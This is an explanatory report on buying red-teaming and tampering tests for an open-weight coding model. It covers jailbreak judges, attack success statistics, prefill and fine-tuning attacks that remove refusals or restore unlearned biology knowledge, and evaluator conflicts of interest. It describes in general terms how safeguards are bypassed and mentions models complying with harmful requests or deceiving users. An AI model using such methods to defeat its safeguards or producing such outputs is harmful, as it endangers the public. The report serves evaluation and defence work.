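The hackers at DEF CON attacked OLMo through a web page from Dreadnode, which also runs Crucible, a free practice site where players try to make a model reveal a secret or break some other rule. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 400 days of play, in which 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges.

Players who used any automation on a challenge solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked only by hand. This doesn't show that a program beats a skilled person, because automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts and manual ones only 8. Players also chose their own methods, and those who automated may have been more skilled or persistent than the rest. Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the logs which sessions were automated, partly by using language models.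 Dreadnode also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells automated testing.

People were quicker when they did succeed, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automation. But this is partly because people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes.

Two sessions show what software and people each add. In one, a program succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. In the other, a person succeeded on the 12th attempt with a playful request unlikely to appear on a standard list of attacks. Mulla and colleagues suggest having people find promising ideas and software try variations on them. The startup could do this cheaply by asking its hired experts to hand over their half-successful attacks each evening, so its engineer can run variations overnight.

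Buyers have less evidence to help them choose between vendors. No public study appears to have had several vendors or expert teams attack the same model under the same rules, so nobody outside the trade can say whether ten days of testing by one firm would find more than ten days by another.

### Who decides that an attack worked

Automated tests usually use a judge model for scoring. It receives the harmful request, the answer and a short rule, and marks the attack as a success or failure. As in AILuminate's jury, the judge may be a trained classifier or a chat model with instructions.

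In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave four judges the same 596 answers, each already labeled by three people. Gao measured each judge's precision (the share of the answers it flagged that were harmful) and recall (the share of the harmful answers that it flagged). By majority vote, the human labelers considered about 270 of the answers, or 45 percent, harmful. The last column below, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the attack success rate that each judge would have produced.

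| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with instructions | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with instructions | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with instructions | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The answers were identical, so the difference between 53 percent and 3 percent comes from the judge. Gao's study is a small preprint by one author. The three chat models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a vendor with a larger model and a carefully written rule would probably do better. The startup can find out by asking the vendor for the judge's precision and recall on a sample of Plover's own answers.

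The chat models' verdicts also depended heavily on tone. When Gao added harmless or polite wording around answers that a chat model had correctly flagged, the model reversed its verdict on 57 to 100 percent of them, depending on the model, compared with 3 percent for the classifier. Safety training could accidentally cause the same error. If Plover learned to apologize before writing the ransomware anyway, a weak judge would score it as safer.

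Judges make the opposite mistake as well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with 6,642 human verdicts on answers from models under attack and found that the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance. People labeled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample contains unusually many hard cases and can't show how many harmful answers judges miss.

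The study gives a good reason to distrust high success rates from attacks that make many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, and a program collects 100 answers to each request. If the errors are independent, the program will record at least one success on about 63 percent of requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), even if the model never complied.

### Why two vendors' rates seldom match

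Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors:

measured rate = (recall × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags. In their example, two models each comply with half of all attacks, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the answers from each, but the measured compliance rates are 60 percent and 46 percent. This happens if the judge catches 90 percent of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30 percent of its harmless ones, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. For the second model, the judge catches 76 percent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 percent of the harmless ones. Two models can therefore appear to differ in safety because one writes in a style that confuses the judge.

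If someone checks a representative sample of answers by hand, the startup can use the formula backward to estimate the true rate. Say a vendor measures 12 percent, and the sample shows that the judge has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The true rate is then about (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 8 percent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends this kind of check for automated evaluations. The guidance doesn't cover red teaming, but this advice applies equally well to it.

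Even with a perfect judge, vendors can count successes differently. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that reported success rates of 89 percent for a new attack and 31 percent for an older one. The new attack counted as successful if any of 392 answers to a request succeeded, while the older one had only one answer per request. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

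Requests labelled harmful may not be very harmful either. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests they sent to Llama 2 from another team's test. One was a question about how to use adult dating apps. Of the ten requests on political activity, the researchers judged that only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if a model had complied. A vendor using a list like this could report an alarming rate of harmful answers for a fairly harmless model.

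Vendors also need to decide whether an answer has to work to count as harmful. The people who labeled answers for Schwinn and colleagues counted malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run, as long as the model was trying to comply, which is a sensible way to test refusals. A vendor that counted only working ransomware would report a lower rate of harmful answers for Plover, and the startup might prefer that rate for estimating actual danger.

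A model's settings can matter more than all of this. When Conley and Chang tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, its failure rate in conversation was 88 percent with reasoning mode off and 43 percent with it on.

Published jailbreak results for one open model, GPT-OSS-20b, vary widely. OpenAI reported that the model refused 96 to 98 percent of attempts, a failure rate of 2 to 4 percent. Cisco measured a failure rate of 6 percent with single prompts, which it considered roughly consistent with OpenAI's figures, and 40 percent in conversation. All of these results could be accurate, but a reader who saw only one would have little idea of the others.

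The startup can sensibly compare rates from before and after a repair if one vendor tests Plover both times with the same requests, number of attempts, judge and settings. Even then, someone should check a sample by hand, because the repair may have changed Plover's style.

### No failures in 300 attempts

If a vendor tries 300 times to get Plover to write ransomware and fails every time, the true success rate could still be about 1 percent.

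If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1 percent, this is about 5 percent. A higher success rate would make 300 failures less likely, so the startup can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no more than about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit (3/300 = 1 percent). Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 attempts with no successes.

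Even a 1% success rate can let many harmful requests through when a model is popular. If downloaders sent Plover 50,000 requests for malware in a year, and those requests resembled the vendor's, up to 500 could succeed.

The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If it catches only 65 percent, as Phi-3.5-mini did in Gao's study, the limit rises to about 1.5 percent. A lack of independence between prompts can raise the limit much more. If the 300 prompts are 30 rewordings of each of ten tricks, and Plover responds the same way to every rewording of a trick, the vendor has in effect made only ten attempts, and the limit is about 26 percent.

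But the most doubtful assumption is that attackers will send prompts like those in the test. The limit applies to the average prompt of the kind the vendor sent, while an attacker can search for one that works. If 1 percent of such prompts worked on Plover every time and the rest never did, someone who found a working prompt would succeed on every later attempt and could post it online for others to use.

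In Crucible's records, only 2 percent of individual attempts succeeded, but players eventually solved 49 percent of the challenges they took on. On the hardest challenge, 14 of more than 55,000 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.03 percent. A vendor who made 300 independent attempts at that rate would find nothing about 91 percent of the time, and might well call the model secure. These challenges were puzzles about secrets and rules, so the exact numbers don't carry over to malware requests.

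Open weights make it easier to search for attacks that work, because the startup can't ban a persistent attacker or see the failed attempts. People who run a model themselves also control parts of its input that a chat-style test may not cover. For example, they can write the start of the model's answer and have it continue from there. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that this method produced harmful answers from every model tested, often more than 95 percent of the time. None of these attacks requires changing the weights, which attackers can also do.

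### Is it security theater?

Security theater means precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer and Sinha (2024) applied the term to AI in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, after surveying research and recent cases of red teaming. They accept that red teaming may be valuable, but they criticize companies and regulators that present it as a cure for every possible risk when people don't agree on what it involves.

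The criticism has continued. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the practice now focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models and has moved away from the broader critical thinking that red teaming originally meant. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges a "healthy dose of skepticism" about the practice and says that red teams should imitate real attacks on complete systems. That advice suits the startup's chat site better than its downloadable weights.

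The best defense of a shallow test is that it finds common flaws quickly. If 5 percent of malware requests get through, 60 independent attempts have a 95 percent chance of exposing the problem at least once, and an engineer can make 60 attempts in an afternoon. It would take about 30,000 attempts to have the same chance of finding a flaw that affects one request in 10,000, but that flaw is also much less likely to help a casual user who tries only twice.

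Finding a flaw is useful even if nobody can reliably calculate how often it occurs. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their criticism because one harmful answer proves that a model can produce it. Engineers can sometimes fix several flaws together. Conley and Chang found that failures on single prompts were concentrated in a few techniques and topics. The most successful technique worked 37.5 percent of the time, more than 14 percentage points above the tenth most successful. They deliberately chose difficult prompts, so these figures don't measure how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use, but they can help developers decide what to fix first.

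This defense applies to red teaming as a way to find flaws, but not to a startup that spends two days on testing, fixes nothing and writes "independently red-teamed" on Plover's download page. Feffer and Sinha's charge fits that case well, even if the testers are excellent. A startup is less likely to do this if it has set a release threshold in advance. If no result would delay the release, the $17,550 for ten expert days mostly pays for the claim on the download page.

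## Do outside tests cover changes that users make to released weights?

Few outside tests cover these changes. A test that only sends prompts to Plover measures the model as the startup published it, but anyone who downloads the weights can train it further. A vendor might correctly report that the original model refuses 99 percent of its requests for ransomware. Within days, someone else could upload a retrained version that refuses none of them.

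Refusals are easy to remove because safety training mostly changes which requests a model refuses and leaves its knowledge in place. Plover learned about encryption and file systems from ordinary code, and it needs that knowledge to be useful. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) further trained gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and they found that this kind of training can preserve a model's scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

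A safeguard test is still worth having, because many people who download Plover will probably run it unchanged. But the startup should assume that retraining will remove the model's refusals, so it should also ask what Plover can do without them, which a tampering test is designed to measure.

### What a tampering test has to specify

A "tampering test" could mean anything from an afternoon of retraining to months of work, so the startup and the vendor need to agree on several details in writing before testing starts.

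Testers need to describe the adversary they are imitating, including its computing power, data and skill, because a hobbyist with a gaming computer and a criminal group with $50,000 would get different results from the same weights. The adversary they choose should reflect who might plausibly want to misuse Plover.

The test also has to measure a capability, since everyone already expects the refusal rate to fall. The startup could reuse its 100 programs with known security holes. Suppose the released version of Plover finds 14 holes, largely because it refuses to examine 60 of the programs. After retraining, it examines all 100 and finds 34.

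That number should be compared with the score of the best existing open model of similar size. If that model finds 31 holes, Plover adds little to what an attacker could already download, and with only 100 programs a difference of three could easily be chance. For a fair comparison, the vendor should retrain that model in the same way, which might raise its score to 36.

Finally, the vendor needs a stopping rule. If it gives up after one disappointing attempt, it will underestimate what an attacker could achieve, but if it tries 50 versions and reports whichever does best on the final test, luck will inflate the score. The usual solution is to train on one set of tasks, use a second set to decide when to stop, and save a third for the final measurement.

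The startup had planned to keep Plover off the download page if the model found more than 30 holes. The released version passes easily, but the modified version fails, even though it is no better than its rival. The startup should apply its threshold to the modified version, because that is what an attacker would use. The comparison with its rival alone doesn't excuse the result, since every developer could make the same argument while open models as a group became steadily more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues similarly warn against judging each release only by what it adds.

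### How quickly suppressed knowledge returns

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that prompt-only tests miss this problem. The team applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training intended to make a model lose particular knowledge, to Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model about the size of Plover. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by another team, for a total of 65 models.

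The knowledge in question was biology that could have both helpful and harmful uses. The researchers measured it with multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test on which guessing gets about 25 percent right. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks that used only prompts and six that changed the model's weights or internal signals. The table shows the original model and the best version from four of the eight methods.

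| Model | Correct before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The representation-rerouting model still had most of the knowledge, but a vendor that only sent it prompts would have reported a score of 28 percent, barely better than guessing. The retraining attacks used at most 16 training steps (small updates to the weights) and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

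TAR resisted tampering best, but its score on a conversation test fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and Che and colleagues found that the model often had trouble writing fluently. A startup that saw only the tampering result might mistake a broken model for a safe one. A tampering test should therefore also check that the model can still perform ordinary tasks.

Tampering also helped predict how much knowledge untried prompts could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The British government's AI Security Institute then contributed prompt attacks that it had kept secret from the researchers defending the models, and retraining did at least as well as these on 60 of the 65. Retraining can therefore provide a cautious estimate of what a skilled person might get from Plover's chat site, though the five exceptions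 show that prompts can sometimes recover more.

The researchers repeated the experiment with nine ready-made versions of Llama 3, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Tampering worked against all the safety training they tried. But every model in the study came from Llama 3 8B, so the exact figures may not apply to other model families. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of red teaming for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention tampering attacks.

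### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran a tampering test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, access to strong training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but not enough money to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget would be at least 40 times the $25,000 that Plover's startup has for all its testing.

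The researchers made one version of the model for biology and another for hacking. They trained the biology version to search the web, gave it specialist data, and had it practice complying with unsafe requests. They trained the hacking version on 264 security puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program to find hidden text. They used a separate public set of puzzles to decide when to stop training and saved the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

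On written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the approximate expert score of 20 percent. The retrained model did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It did slightly better than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one biology test and worse on the others. OpenAI considered o3 to be below its "High" danger level.

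The hacking version barely improved on the original. Its score on professional puzzles was within the margin of error, and no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures came mostly from general problems such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had also trained it extensively to use tools. A small model with less of that training might gain more from the same retraining, so the startup can't assume that the effect on Plover would be small.

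OpenAI first compared gpt-oss-120b mainly with DeepSeek R1, but two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out before the study ended. They were close enough to gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI concluded that releasing it would add little to the biological risk. The researchers did not retrain these rivals, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss-120b look more dangerous relative to them than it was. This makes the conclusion about added risk more believable, but it doesn't show that the absolute risk was low.

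Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker might have drawn more capability from the model. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The results also reflect the open models and attack methods of August 2025, so a developer releasing a model today could reuse the study's design but couldn't rely on its findings as reassurance about the new model.

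### What the outside reviewers did

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers received an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR submitted 17 of these recommendations. METR (2025) says it could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. The early results it saw came from a modified version of a different model, o4-mini. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss-120b.

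Even so, the review improved the evaluation where its conclusion was most open to doubt. OpenAI's o3 had scored below the experts on only one of four biology tests, the one that asked it to find errors in laboratory procedures. A good score on that test could therefore have pushed a model into the High category. METR recommended training gpt-oss-120b on material more like the test, and OpenAI added laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes. The modified model still scored below the experts, and its training on similar material makes that result more convincing.

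METR also asked what results would count as High, and was less satisfied with the answer. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not reveal them. An outsider can therefore check how OpenAI ran the test, but not what result would have stopped the release.

The review also excluded an important risk of open weights, which is that an adversary could start from a version that a well-funded company had already improved. METR gives the example of a biology startup that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's hypothetical adversary had to do all the work itself.

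Beyond reviewing the method, SecureBio tested the modified model with its own questions and manual red teaming. It judged the model generally better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1 but less reliable than o3. However, OpenAI had done the retraining, so no outsider independently tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls work like METR's a "methodology review" and warns that it can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the tests.

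### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned something dangerous, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch. For some of the models, they removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data.

A program first looked for words associated with the topic. The stricter version of the filter removed every document with enough of these words, about 8 percent of the main training data. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

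They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (pieces of words). The filtering withstood this far better than the best existing protections, which other researchers had usually undone within a few hundred steps.

The filtered models' protection also held up better against changes not meant to remove it. Retraining these models on Wikipedia text did not increase their knowledge of dangerous biology. Circuit breaking, a rival protection that scrambles a model's internal handling of a topic, quickly stopped working after the same retraining. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to write fiction could remove that kind of protection without noticing.

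O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio would get 46 percent of the questions right. A retrained model might learn that trick and appear to have learned biology. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test that did not show the options together. A buyer should ask whether a vendor's tampering test includes similar checks.

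Resistance to 10,000 steps shows only that a model can withstand an inexpensive attack. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which comes to about $136 at an assumed $4 an hour for each processor. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training data would be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But an attacker who found suitable data online would not have to pay that.

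Filtering also failed to stop a model from answering questions about dangerous biology when the researchers supplied a passage containing the missing information, much as a search tool would. Circuit breaking helped, but no protection withstood retraining combined with supplied text. Testing the weights alone could therefore miss what the model can do once a user connects it to the internet.

OpenAI had less success when it roughly halved several sets of biology data for training gpt-oss-120b. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model may learn most of a subject from half the documents, and O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of them.

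Filtering probably wouldn't do as much for Plover. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Much of what Plover would need to write ransomware appears in ordinary code. Filtering would also require the startup to train a model from scratch, which a group that fine-tunes someone else's model cannot do. Such a group can at least ask what the original developer filtered out.

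The three studies imitated very different attackers, as the table shows.

| | Che and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Up to 16 training steps | Perhaps millions of dollars | 17 hours on two processors |
| Data | Up to 128 examples | Specialist data, some made for the study | About 24,000 biology documents |
| Capability | Biology questions | Biology and hacking | Biology questions |
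| Baseline | The model before unlearning | Three open models and o3 | The same model without filtering |
| When to stop | A fixed number of steps | A separate set of puzzles, for hacking | Two passes through the data |

No common standard stops a developer from truthfully calling a model "tamper-resistant" after it passes the first of these tests, even if it would fail the third. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus across the field, and the right strength for a simulated attacker is a good example. Any such test also shows only the minimum an attacker could achieve, because a more skilled one may do better. Since the weights stay in circulation, that attacker could use methods invented years after release.

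### Open developers can offer full access

Retraining a model requires more access than most evaluators of closed models get. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that evaluators need this access, because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and a dangerous ability may stay hidden until someone retrains the model.

Closed laboratories have reason to hesitate before sharing weights with auditors, because a copy could leak. The paper suggests safeguards such as letting auditors run experiments through a controlled connection or work in a secure building. A startup that plans to publish Plover can send the vendor the file. It should still have the vendor sign a confidentiality agreement, since the startup might decide not to publish after a bad test result. After release, an evaluator can test the weights without an agreement or the startup's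 help.

This is an advantage over a closed laboratory, but auditors still depend on the startup for the training data, some of which may belong to other people. If Plover began as another company's model, the startup may never have had the original training data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box results faithfully show how a system would behave in practice. That is a good argument for testing Plover's chat site with prompts, but a weaker one for testing the downloadable weights that way, because in practice people will also use altered copies of Plover.

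A vendor that has the weights also won't necessarily modify them. Its report could state that the testers had full white-box access even if they only ran Plover on their own server and sent it prompts. The startup should ask for a list of what the testers modified, and customers should look for one in the report.

### Tampering tests are hard to buy

Few of the tests on sale to startups cover what happens when users tamper with a model's weights. Gray Swan and Check Point don't include this in their standard packages, and automated platforms only send prompts, which can't alter weights. Gray Swan sells tamper-resistant safety training, but a customer would still want someone else to test how well it works.

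Nonprofits don't fill the gap in testing for changes that users make to released weights. METR's part in the gpt-oss study was to review the method, and SecureBio tested a model that OpenAI had already modified. The studies by Che and O'Brien were research collaborations, with contributors from universities, nonprofits and the AI Security Institute, so a small developer can't simply order one.

Some testing firms employ people with the right skills. Che and colleagues included researchers from Haize Labs and Apollo Research, but neither firm is likely to take on a small developer's model. A startup might persuade a security consultancy to do the job as a custom project. The startup would need to ask whether the consultants have fine-tuned models before, because experience in breaking into networks is little help with that.

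The startup can also divide the work, as OpenAI did. The startup's engineer would retrain Plover on a private server, and the outside experts would then test the modified version. Any automated platform that can connect to the original can also connect to the modified version. If the retraining took a week of the engineer's time ($4,000) and 100 hours on a processor at $4 an hour ($400), it would cost $4,400. The startup could afford that by giving up two or three of the ten expert days in its first budget.

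Under this arrangement, the startup decides how hard to attack its own model, and an engineer who hopes to release Plover soon may not look for better ways to make it dangerous. An outside reviewer could reduce this problem by reading the plan beforehand and suggesting stronger attempts, as METR did for OpenAI. The startup should also keep the modified weights private and delete them after the tests. OpenAI did not publish its modified models and described its training methods only in general terms.

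### Subjects that most testers can't cover

Some hazards take more than money to test properly, and in biology the first obstacle is expertise. For one of OpenAI's tests, scientists with doctorates described laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online. Twelve scientists then took the test to provide a human score. For questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, which has experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. A general red-teaming firm could ask Plover the same questions but might not know whether the answers were right.

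The need for secrecy is another obstacle. A detailed set of questions and answers about biological weapons would help the people it is meant to guard against, and so would a model trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed, even though they worked only with harmless substitutes. SecureBio also restricts access to its virology questions. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside testers particularly helpful in specialized or classified subjects, but adds that few organizations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely.

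A university group with an open biology model can use public tests such as WMDP-Bio for an early indication of what the model knows. A high score doesn't prove that the model could help someone make a weapon, but the group should then approach a specialist such as SecureBio before publishing the weights. A low score may rise if users retrain the model or connect it to the internet.

The law is the main obstacle to testing whether a model can produce sexual images of children, because in many countries it applies to testers too. A tampering test would be even harder to run legally than a test with prompts. A realistic attacker might retrain the model on abuse images, and a tester could not lawfully collect those images without special authority, which a contract with the developer doesn't provide.

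The developer of an open image model should therefore ask a prospective tester what legal permission it has, in which countries, and whether that permission covers retraining. If it doesn't, the tester can still examine how the developer removed abuse material and other sexual images from the training data, and an organization like Thorn may be able to advise on this. The report should then state that nobody tested a modified version of the model for this hazard, so that a company considering hosting the model doesn't assume otherwise.

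## What conflicts of interest do evaluators have, and what limits them?

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it would gain more from one test result than from another. It could skew the result without lying. When testing Plover, for example, it could end every conversation after three turns, allow one attempt at each request instead of ten, or use a judge that misses most malware. Each choice would lower Plover's measured attack success rate, and the evaluator could defend each one as a way to save money.

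### The developer chooses and pays

A vendor that hopes for repeat business has a reason to test the client's model leniently. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they sold, many of them backed by risky mortgages. A bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. The official American inquiry reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

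Rating agencies had long argued that their reputation for accuracy was worth more to them than any single fee. AI testers could argue the same, but a reputation suffers only if somebody discovers the mistake. Mortgage defaults exposed the bad ratings within a couple of years. If a criminal uses Plover to write ransomware, the victim will probably never learn which model wrote it or who tested that model.

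Even if every vendor is honest, a startup can also order several tests and publish only the best result. Suppose three firms test Plover with different prompts and judges, and measure success rates of 5, 8 and 13 percent. The startup could then publish only the 5 percent result. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their question, methods and system version before testing starts. This would stop a vendor from changing the test halfway through, but it wouldn't reveal the other two tests, so a bank considering Plover should ask how many the startup ordered.

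Some funding arrangements limit a company's control over the reviewers it pays for. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million. Meta can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, though the board still needs Meta to refill the trust. The pooled funds proposed by Kalkar et al. and by Koivula and Tlaie would go further by also picking the tester.

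### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that this separation matters comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The regulator already required yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

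In the experiment, researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks more closely earned more.

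Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which favored the plants.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they were also more truthful about the plants in the new system, so the difference didn't come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

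A red-teaming vendor faces an incentive much like the one in Gujarat. If Plover's startup has promised not to publish a model with a success rate above 10 percent, a customer should be a little suspicious of a reported rate of 9 percent.

Other parts of the experiment are harder to transfer. An engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney and expect roughly the same reading, but two honest red teams can get very different results from the same model. Random assignment works when auditors are interchangeable, but a biology specialist can't stand in for a malware specialist. The Gujarat plants also had a reason to clean up once the readings were accurate, because a regulator could punish them, whereas nobody would punish the startup. Because the researchers changed the assignment, payment and checking together, the results can't show how much each change would achieve alone.

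Checking is the easiest part for a small developer to copy. If a vendor collects 500 answers from Plover, the startup can pay someone else to rescore a random 100 of them. At two minutes an answer, that takes less than three and a half hours. Rescoring would show whether the vendor scored too generously, but not whether it sent easy prompts.

### Anthropic and Accenture

A dispute over who should pay evaluators of frontier AI broke out in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On September 18, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the project over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

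Anthropic said that it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group the previous December, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Anthropic's model, Claude. Accenture makes money by helping companies adopt Claude, and a damaging report from its own evaluators could hurt those sales. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025), so switching to OpenAI wouldn't remove the conflict.

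On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. Under the letter's conditions, frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator, and it should have no other significant commercial business with them. It should also accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. On a plain reading, Accenture's work on Claude breaks the condition about other business.

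Accenture, however, can hire evaluators on a scale few nonprofits could match, and it would depend little on Anthropic's money. Even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3 percent of Accenture's roughly $70 billion annual revenue. But the managers of Faculty, the much smaller unit that does the testing, may depend heavily on keeping this one client.

### METR's money and social ties

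METR avoids this problem by refusing money from AI companies and their executives, and Anthropic was negotiating for METR to take part in the embedded evaluations at its own expense. Critics still question METR's independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP. METR's rule prevents Anthropic from paying it but doesn't rule out close ties between their people.

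That second charge applies to much of the field. Kalkar and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that evaluators and laboratory staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. Such evaluators might report everything they find and still neglect a danger nobody in their circle worries about. Kalkar and colleagues point out that forensic science had to develop safeguards against bias because expertise and good intentions were not enough to prevent it.

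Jobs and shares can tie evaluators to AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie note that evaluators who used to work at AI companies may own shares they can't sell for some time. An evaluator may also hope to work for the company it is testing. Koivula and Tlaie suggest replacing a company's assessors after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies.

Disclosure and separation are more practical than banning everyone with ties to a laboratory, which would leave very few skilled evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of METR's embedded team. Plover's startup can't separate staff within a two-person testing firm, but it can ask whether the testers are friends of the founders, own shares in the startup or have the same investors.

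### The developer controls what gets published

A fair test does little for the public if the developer can withhold the result. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, according to two people familiar with negotiations over embedded evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication. Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence the month before.

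Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted the power to redact confidential information but not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

AI developers have trade secrets that an evaluator could pass to a rival, but the same information may also be evidence of danger. For instance, a description of how a developer trained its model could help competitors and also explain why the model deceives its users.

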